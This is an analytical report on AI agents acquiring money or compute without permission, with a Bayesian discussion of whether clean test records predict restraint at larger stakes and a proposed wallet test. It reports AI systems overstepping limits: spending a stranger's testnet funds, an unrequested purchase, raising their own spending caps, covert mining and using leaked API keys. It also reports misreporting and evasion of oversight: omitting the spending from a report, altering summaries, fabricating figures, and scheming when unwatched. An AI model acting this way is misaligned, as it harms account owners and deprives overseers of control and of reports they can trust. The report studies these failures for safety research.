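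The model tried the faucets and got nothing. It then looked for accounts whose credentials were public, checked 362 addresses, and picked one with enough test ETH. It signed a transaction from that account, and the deployment worked. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, during a review of earlier model activity.

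The instructions give the model some excuse. Punto Informatico's *Agente di OpenAI ruba token da un wallet senza autorizzazione* reports that they explicitly allowed the model to deploy compatible contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. Deployment costs a fee, and permission to do something usually includes permission to pay its ordinary costs. But OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet and, in words quoted by Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently". That describes a lack of permission, not an explicit ban. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) goes further, reporting that the model was not allowed to spend from such wallets.

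The account belonged to someone else, so OpenAI's instructions could not have authorised the payment, even if they didn't forbid it. The model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", but it had little evidence for this. According to Engadget, it had also inferred that somebody was using the account in an automated scheme to collect tokens from faucets, which would mean the account was in regular use. Some developers may not mind if others borrow their test tokens, but the model had no indication that this one had agreed, and public credentials only made the account easy to spend from.

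The model recognised a problem. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes its reasoning: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" It then concluded that the funds were abandoned and Sepolia tokens were "valueless". In the lines Protos quotes, the model never considered who could have given permission. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but this passage makes a simple oversight unlikely. The model could easily have finished the rest of the work and told OpenAI that it needed a funded wallet.

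Tom's Hardware suggests the model probably didn't realise it was doing anything wrong, because it knew it was in a test environment. That may explain why it settled the ethical question so quickly. But outsiders use Sepolia too, so the account's owner was a real person or organisation, unlike the suppliers in a simulated vending business.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the model spent only what it needed. The Paypers reports that it moved no ETH to another wallet and that the account paid only the deployment fees. The model could sign for the account, so it could have transferred the whole balance. OpenAI redacted an amount from the reasoning it published, but anyone who knows the address can look up the fees on Sepolia's public ledger.

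The model reported the task as complete and did not mention the account. Engadget wrote that it "hid the act". Protos used the subheading "Let's keep quiet in the final report", but Protos wrote those words; they are not from the model's reasoning. The published reasoning covers the decision to spend but not the decision to leave the spending out of the report. Tom's Hardware makes the milder guess that the model had already justified the payment and saw nothing left to explain. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes. Those edits are evidence of concealment, but the failure to mention the wallet may not have been deliberate concealment.

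The payment was therefore unsanctioned, and the model made it after raising the ethical question itself. The payment served the assigned task, and the model didn't disclose it. By this report's definition, that is a failure of restraint. It happened in only one run, and OpenAI hasn't said how many runs there were.

### The defence that no one was harmed

The model's reasoning contains the usual defence of such an act, which has some merit. Rules about other people's property exist largely to prevent losses. Sepolia tokens have no market price, and anyone else could have spent these. If the owner lost nothing of value, asking for permission looks like a formality.

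OpenAI replied that the model had judged for itself how much harm the payment would do and had substituted that judgment for the account holder's permission. This objection applies regardless of the size of the loss, because the account holder was entitled to decide.

There are practical reasons for leaving the decision with the owner. An owner may know that a test planned for the next morning needs the whole balance, but an agent that sees only the account can't know that. Punto Informatico points out that the owner now has to obtain new tokens. Tokens with no price can still be hard to replace, and the model had unusually good evidence of this because it had just failed to get any itself. The model was also badly placed to judge the harm impartially, because only one answer would let it finish the task.

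OpenAI could also have been worse off. Many smart contracts give special powers to the account that deployed them, and anyone could obtain the credentials for the account that deployed these. If these contracts gave it such powers, strangers could have taken control of them, and the trading prototype relied on them. One sentence in the final report would have been enough to warn the prototype's next user.

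According to Mowshowitz, the newer Model Spec lists being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, and being honest and transparent separately, so a harmless act can still breach the other two. OpenAI appears to have written this version after the incident, so it is a way to classify the failures, not a rule the model ignored.

The defence does show that the case was mild. The account holder lost nothing that anyone would have bought, though a headline about stolen crypto suggests that the victim lost money.

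### Groceries, invoices and mined coins

A better-known purchase involved real money, though the agent was probably less aware of what it was doing. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. He asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen without checking with him, for $31.43 including delivery charges. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation before placing an order, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

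Fowler had asked only for a search, so the purchase was unauthorized, though the money was his own and the eggs were for him. Operator most likely mistook a request to find eggs for a request to buy them, much like the misunderstanding in the desktop example. The case is good evidence that the confirmation step was unreliable, but Operator may not have recognized any limit on what it could do, so the purchase is poor evidence that it would knowingly exceed one.

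In *I-HITL*, a 2026 paper from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run when asked only to pay invoices. This count doesn't show how often any one model would do it. Anyone auditing an agent should check who last changed its cap, because payments that stay under the cap prove little if the agent set it.

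*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent that used the team's processors for crypto mining, among other things, during training. Crypto mining is computing work that a blockchain rewards with new coins, and the team reported that it was neither requested nor needed for any task. The team was training the agent, ROME, for programming work by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. It then compared the alerts with its training records and found that they coincided with periods when the agent was calling tools and running code.

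The team had provided its processors for training, so mining on them was clearly outside the mandate. ROME used up computing time that somebody else was paying for, though it didn't make a payment itself. The matching times are reasonable evidence that the agent's code, rather than a thief, started the mining.

Firewall alerts don't show why an agent started mining cryptocurrency. An agent that runs thousands of commands while training on programming tasks might start a mining program in a confused attempt at something else, perhaps after finding one in the code it was working with. An agent planning to earn money would trigger the same alerts. The agent's reasoning before the tool calls would help distinguish these explanations, as would the address due to receive the coins.

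### How such acts come to light

OpenAI learned of the test-network spending from a review, and the ROME team learned of the mining from a firewall, rather than from the agents themselves. A person will soon notice if an agent buys groceries with their card, but if it spends from a stranger's account, the person it works for gets no bill. The blockchain ledger doesn't help much either, because it records a valid signature but not who made it.

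Reviewing a sample of an agent's runs is a weak way to find rare acts. If ten runs contain an unsanctioned payment and reviewers read a random 1 percent of all runs, their chance of seeing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. They would need 69 such runs to have an even chance of finding one.

OpenAI now says that its monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets live internet access in cases like this. Full coverage is a large improvement on sampling, but a monitor that checks every log can still miss violations. For example, the log-checking program that Hua and colleagues built missed more than a third of the runs that contained a violation.

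Companies also choose which cases to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework under which any employee can flag an incident and ask for disclosure, and technical staff decide whether to disclose it. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes the company's aim of publishing soon after it observes a problem, "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behavior". OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. If more cases of unsanctioned spending appear in the coming months, the reason may be the framework rather than a change in the models.

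A company can have mixed motives for publishing. These reports embarrass OpenAI, which makes them more believable, but they also advertise how resourceful its models are. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's candour about an earlier misaligned model and said the company had kept that report off its official account because it worried about looking self-promotional. Other companies may have had similar incidents and published nothing, so ranking companies by the number of cases they have disclosed would be a mistake.

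### Acquisition for a task and accumulation

Safety researchers worry most about accumulation, in which an agent gathers more money or computing power than its task requires and keeps the excess for later use. This differs from taking what a task needs without permission. In the test-network case, the agent took only what the task cost, as far as the published facts go, because the account lost only the fees. Taking more than the task requires isn't enough by itself to count as accumulation. Operator spent $31.43 on a task that should have cost nothing, but all of it went on Fowler's groceries.

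In nearly every recorded case, the agent acquired resources to complete a task. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, a user wanted earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. It used what it found without authorisation, and when it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. The raised spending caps arose while agents were paying invoices. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test, and Fortune (2026) stresses that they weren't pursuing a goal of their own choosing. An OpenAI post about models that work on long tasks describes the tendency as taking "unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal".

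Two earlier cases aren't accumulation, though they can look like it. Truth Terminal posted that it wanted money but could not have taken any. The shop agent Claudius was trying to protect the shop's stock when it offered somebody $10 an hour to be its security officer.

That leaves ROME as the only candidate for accumulation. Its mining produced a surplus, since the coins had value and the task didn't need them. It is unclear whether the agent meant to keep the coins or could have used them. The evidence so far includes several clear cases of unauthorised acquisition for a task, but no confirmed case of accumulation.

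The absence of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few of these agents had any use for a surplus. A model in a training run typically stops when the task is over and has no later task to spend leftover funds on. A better test would let an agent keep its wallet and notes from one task to the next, put more unguarded money within reach than any task requires, and vary what the tasks cost. If the agent took money without permission but the amount rose and fell with the cost of the task, it would be acquiring money for the task, whereas if it built up a reserve, it would be accumulating money.

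Mowshowitz considers the behaviour no less worrying when the agent is acting for the task. Writing about the Hugging Face attack in *AI #178*, he argued that the models "just want to complete tasks", including by methods that they know the user didn't intend and had tried to block. He calls this severe misalignment, expects it to get worse by default, and thinks better sandboxes and supervision won't fix it. His argument fits instrumental convergence, an older idea in AI safety that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as money and access, because these help with almost any goal. On that view, an agent can become dangerous without being greedy if it has a demanding task and is willing to act without permission.

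The test-network case supports part of this. The model overrode a stranger's claim to an account to finish an ordinary assignment. But it took only enough for the fee, and an agent trying to gather resources would have had no reason to stop there. The task, rather than the owner's permission, limited what it took.

A task limits how much money an agent needs only if the task has an end. Deploying a few contracts costs a certain amount, and the agent needs no more than that. Vending-Bench 2 sets no such limit because it instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. Every additional dollar serves that task, so an agent that took money without permission under that instruction would be accumulating money and doing its assigned work at the same time.

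## How far results from small balances carry to larger stakes

Most of the agents in these cases and trials had access to very little money. The buyers in Agent Money Benchmark often paid a fraction of a cent at a time, and Claudius ran its first shop from a small fridge. An owner deciding whether to let an agent pay a company's suppliers has to judge how much the agent's behaviour would change with more money at stake.

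### Two readings of a clean record

Some researchers treat good conduct with a small wallet as a track record. Chen and colleagues recommend that clients base each model's spending authority on its measured performance. Agents in their trials were allowed to spend real money and could lose it on bad payments, so a model that avoided such payments had already done what its next client would want. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it called running a small shop a preliminary test of managing resources.

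Other researchers doubt that a model's conduct under test shows how it will behave later. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that recognises an evaluation may change its behaviour, so that the evaluation "no longer measures what it claims to". *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberate form of this called scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its definition draws on 2023 work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the risks of AI, saw no sign of scheming in the Hugging Face attack, but when commenting on it to Fortune he described the worry as a model that "pretends that it's pursuing the goal, but actually pursues a different goal".

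A strategic agent that would take money only when doing so benefited it would behave exactly like an honest one while its wallet was small and people were watching.

### Three agents with the same record

Three hypothetical agents show what a clean record can and can't establish. The honest agent never takes money without permission. The impulsive agent takes it 5 percent of the time it has the chance, whatever the sum. The patient agent takes it only when the sum is large and it is unlikely to be caught.

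Suppose an agent of unknown type has 80 opportunities to take a small sum while people watch, and takes nothing. An honest agent would always produce this record, and so would a patient one. An impulsive agent would produce it with probability 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.017, if the opportunities are independent. By Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds that the agent is impulsive rather than honest by about 0.017, but doesn't change the odds that it is patient rather than honest.

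The table applies this to an owner who starts out 60 percent confident that the agent is honest. The starting figures are invented.

| Type of agent | Probability before | Chance of 80 clean trials | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 1 | 85.1% |
| Impulsive | 30% | 0.017 | 0.7% |
| Patient | 10% | 1 | 14.2% |

The trials nearly ruled out the impulsive type, so the owner should now think it more likely than before that the agent is honest, and also more likely that it is patient. The agent is still six times as likely to be honest as patient, as it was before the trials, and another thousand trials of the same kind would not change that ratio.

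The track-record reading therefore holds for agents that misbehave at a steady rate, but the strategic reading is correct for agents that wait. How much an owner should worry about an agent that waits depends on how likely one was before the trials, which the trials can't establish. An owner who put the chance at one in 1,000 beforehand would put it at about one in 700 afterward, and might reasonably carry on. No case of accumulation has been confirmed, which is some reason to start with a low estimate.

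### What zero failures leave open

An agent with a clean record may still fail at a low, steady rate. If an agent has no failures in *n* independent encounters, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it met in Agent Money Benchmark, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. For 80 clean trials, the limit is 3.7 percent.

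Whether a 2.3 percent failure rate is acceptable depends on how much money is at stake. When each trap costs a tenth of a cent, an agent could fall for all of them and lose very little. With $10,000 payments, an agent that lost the full amount 2.3 percent of the time would lose an average of $230 per encounter. An owner who wanted to be 95 percent confident that the average loss was below $1 would need to show that the failure rate was below 0.01 percent, which would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

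This calculation assumes that the rate stays the same as the sums grow, but it could rise or fall. An agent may check a $10,000 invoice more carefully than a bill for a tenth of a cent. Small stakes can also give it an excuse that large ones would not. According to The Block, the OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens had reasoned that they had no real-world value, so it might have left real money alone. But larger sums attract more determined attackers, and a patient agent would pass up small sums and take only large ones.

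There is a little evidence on how models respond to the amount alone. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say. When the researchers changed the amounts, units and system prompts, DeepSeek and Claude models behaved much the same, while others were far more erratic. This mildly supports extrapolating from small sums for those two families. But the game lets the player keep everything, so a generous split is not evidence that a model would leave money alone when taking it is forbidden.

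### Whether models recognise tests

The strategic reading holds only if agents can tell a test from ordinary use, and models have become fairly good at this. Li and colleagues showed 12 models the records of 746 interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary interaction, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest release scored highest. The models that topped Agent Money Benchmark are newer still, so they may well do better.

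Li and colleagues also summarise findings from 2025 on whether models can tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues tested nine models and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work, the category that includes payments. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned suspicion less than 1 percent of the time, so a model that voices none may still have it.

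None of this shows that models behave well only because they recognise tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice. Other experiments they cite give stronger support to the view that models behave well strategically. Researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

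Real money removes one clue that an agent is in a test, but others remain. Claudius discovered that Anthropic had described parts of its shop inaccurately. For example, it had been told it was using e-mail when it was talking to people through Slack. An agent asked to buy a company filing for a tenth of a cent and submit an expense report might also suspect a test, even though the payment is real.

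Such clues limit what even a well-aimed trial can show. Suppose researchers offer the patient agent a large sum in an apparently unwatched account, and that it believes the set-up one time in five and always takes the money when it does. If its belief in each trial is independent of the others, the agent would get through 20 trials without taking anything only about 1 percent of the time. But if all 20 trials share the same giveaway, the agent either believes all of them or none, so it has an 80 percent chance of a clean record however many trials the researchers run. In the earlier example, such a record would make the agent seven and a half times as likely to be honest as patient, up from six times.

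### What is peculiar to money

Money is useful for testing because researchers can raise the stakes by changing the amount while keeping the task the same. In ordinary use, however, supervision tends to increase with the sum. Gong recommends automating small payments for pre-approved purchases and calling in a human for unusual amounts or new counterparties. This is sensible, but owners will then collect many records of small unsupervised payments and very few of large ones, which are the ones the strategic reading concerns.

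Small payments can also add up to a large sum. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that individually valid transactions, when repeated or split, may together exceed what the owner intended. An agent with a $20 limit per payment could take $20,000 in a thousand payments. Whether the stakes are small therefore depends on the total the agent can take over time.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) counts pseudonymity (the ledger shows addresses, not names) among the properties of crypto that create new routes to harm. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues make the same point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 review for IC3, a cryptocurrency research initiative based at several universities. They note that an anonymous operator can run a misbehaving agent, which makes it hard to tie a bad reputation to anyone. An agent might therefore judge discovery unlikely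 even though anyone can look up the transfer.

Irreversible transfers weaken the usual method of building trust, which is to start with a low spending limit and raise it after good behaviour. An employer who does this with a new cashier expects to catch a dishonest one while the losses are still small. But an agent that waits for a higher limit before stealing takes a large sum the first time, and no company can reverse a transfer on a public blockchain. Allen and colleagues sum up the problem as "reputation is retrospective while damage is prospective". They recommend limits that apply before money is spent, such as spending caps, backed by automatic suspension once an agent's spending becomes abnormal.

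Irreversibility also makes ordinary overcharging more serious. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes a genuine seller that passes identity checks and delivers the service but charges 30 percent more than its listed price. The overcharge is 0.3 cents on a one-cent search but $3,000 on a $10,000 order, and the buyer can't reverse the payment.

The law also gives owners less protection against an agent than against an employee. A cashier who steals can be fired and prosecuted, which may be part of why cashiers behave well. An agent can lose its wallet, but any legal penalty would have to fall on a person or company. Allen and colleagues write that financial regulation mainly applies where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, and that it is unclear against whom the rules could be enforced if no human directed an agent's transactions.

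### What an agent could do with the funds

A patient agent has no reason to take money it can't use, so the strategic reading also depends on what the agent could buy with it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes secure hardware in which an agent can create and seal its own keys, so that even its deployer can't extract them. It also describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, launch tokens to pay their running costs and produce successor agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents able to acquire, manage and spend resources are a qualitatively new class of AI system.

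Allen and colleagues think people exaggerate what a wallet does. They argue that it improves neither an agent's ability to act on its own judgement nor its ability to resist being shut down. A wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for approval, but the operator can still switch off the servers. That seems right for every shop and benchmark described so far, where a company could have stopped the agent at any time.

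They still take the longer-term danger seriously. They use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether deployed for that purpose or escaped from an ordinary service. Their review reports that models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine but have not managed the whole process on outside infrastructure, where they struggled with identity checks in particular. The second finding comes from tests of earlier models, and the review stresses that these abilities are improving quickly. Money might help with the identity checks, since an agent could pay a person to open an account.

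An agent that leaves $20 in its wallet may be honest, or it may have nothing worth spending it on, since so small a sum buys little that an agent might want. A test with a much larger sum would be more informative.

### Whether manipulability predicts restraint

Tests of manipulability are much more common than tests of restraint, so it would be useful if their results also predicted restraint. The two may be linked, because an agent that reads permission too broadly could fail both kinds of test. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents against online fraud, 317 of the 354 deceived agents that had voiced a concern gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. Agents that detected the fraud often wrote that the user's request did not authorise the website's terms. An agent that takes "up to $50" as permission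 for any purchase below $50 will pay an invented fee, and it might also buy a subscription that nobody suggested.

Agent Money Benchmark also provides weak evidence of a link. Across its 12 models, the pass rates for keeping to a budget and for handling dishonest sellers correlate at about 0.76. But general competence could explain most of this, and the budget tasks are a poor test of restraint. Some models are also exceptions, notably Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did far better with budgets than with dishonest sellers.

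Resistance to one kind of trick doesn't even reliably predict resistance to another. After voicing a concern, the agents in *ScamWorld* still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23 percent), but in only three of 360 episodes where the request involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet. An owner who tested only whether an agent gives away its keys would be far too confident that it handles payments safely.

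If patience and resistance to fraud are linked at all, a patient agent is probably harder to defraud. Waiting for a large sum and judging the risk of discovery takes skill, and an agent with that skill should also be good at spotting a false invoice. A high score on resisting fraud is therefore no evidence that an agent isn't waiting for a larger sum.

Even perfect restraint wouldn't make an easily manipulated agent safe, because someone else could use it to do harm. In the Grok and Bankrbot theft, only the attacker seems to have been trying to acquire anything. Anthropic raises the related possibility that criminals could use an agent that is good at business to finance their activities. They wouldn't need to trick it, because it would already be working for them. The bad actor could also be another AI, such as a patient agent with no wallet that tries to manipulate an honest but gullible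 agent that has one.

Keeping each wallet small gives only partial protection against attackers. Allen and colleagues note that prompts written to defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. If one message worked on 10,000 wallets holding $50 each, the attacker would collect $500,000, which would justify far more effort than a single wallet would. Results from small balances therefore probably understate how often determined attackers succeed.

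Outside checks like the one in APort Vault would also help against a patient agent, as long as the agent couldn't change the mandate. Hua and colleagues point out that a program can compare a payment with a cap or a list of recipients without establishing intent.

### A test that would separate the readings

A better test would start with a written mandate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), which studies the signed permissions that agents present to crypto wallets, shows that a permission must limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment to protect the person giving it. A test mandate could let the agent pay a named data supplier up to $30 in total before Friday, and forbid it to use any other client's funds. Without that ban, people could argue afterwards about what the agent thought it was allowed to do. The researchers could place the ban among the other rules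 of an ordinary office policy so that it doesn't stand out.

They would then put another client's account within the agent's reach and vary two things separately, the balance in that account and whether anyone appears to be monitoring it. The researchers would own every account involved, so the transfers could be real and the money recoverable. With 300 opportunities in each condition, the three hypothetical agents would produce these results:

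| Balance in the other account | Apparent monitoring | Honest | Impulsive | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Yes | 0 | About 15 | 0 |
| $50 | No | 0 | About 15 | 0 |
| $50,000 | Yes | 0 | About 15 | 0 |
| $50,000 | No | 0 | About 15 | About 60, if it believes one set-up in five |

Similar theft rates in all four conditions would support the track-record reading, because the small, watched trials would have predicted behavior in the others. Thefts only in the last condition would support the strategic reading. Real models may fit neither pattern. Ruan and colleagues varied goals, pressure, hints and oversight separately across 400 simulated scenarios, and found that monitoring an agent's actions but not its reasoning increased scheming in several commercial models. Researchers therefore can't assume that an agent will behave better when it believes it is being watched.

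The wording about monitoring also needs care. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) compared models told that researchers were monitoring them with models told that nobody was. It also tested models told that researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring the session. Including that version would help separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of mentioning researchers.

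Each condition would need a matched control in which the only difference is that the other client has agreed to let the agent use its account for the same purchase. If the agent doesn't use the account even then, it may be unable to, and leaving the money alone in the main test is not evidence of restraint. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) contains a similar comparison. Four models reported the finances of a simulated company and were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the two profitable years correctly, so inability is unlikely to explain false reports in the loss-making years. A version of the wallet test in which a stranger suggests using the other account would measure manipulability in the same models.

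An opportunity should count only if the agent found the account and could spend from it. The researchers would also need to estimate how believable the set-up was. They could mix the test records with records of real purchases and ask fresh copies of the model which were tests, as Li and colleagues did. If the copies easily identified the unmonitored $50,000 runs, a clean result in those runs would be weak evidence of restraint. To make the runs harder to identify, the researchers could begin each one from a real customer's conversation and have the model continue from just before payment. They should also vary the businesses and the wording, so that a single giveaway doesn't reveal every run as a test.

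Finally, the researchers should publish the scenarios and scoring rules before the first run. The rules need to cover the total taken over a run, attempts that software blocked, and money that the agent used but did not report. The results should include every scenario, even those in which no agent takes anything. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, which suited their aim of finding what makes scheming more common. In a test of restraint, the same filter would discard many opportunities that agents had declined and make theft look more common than it was.
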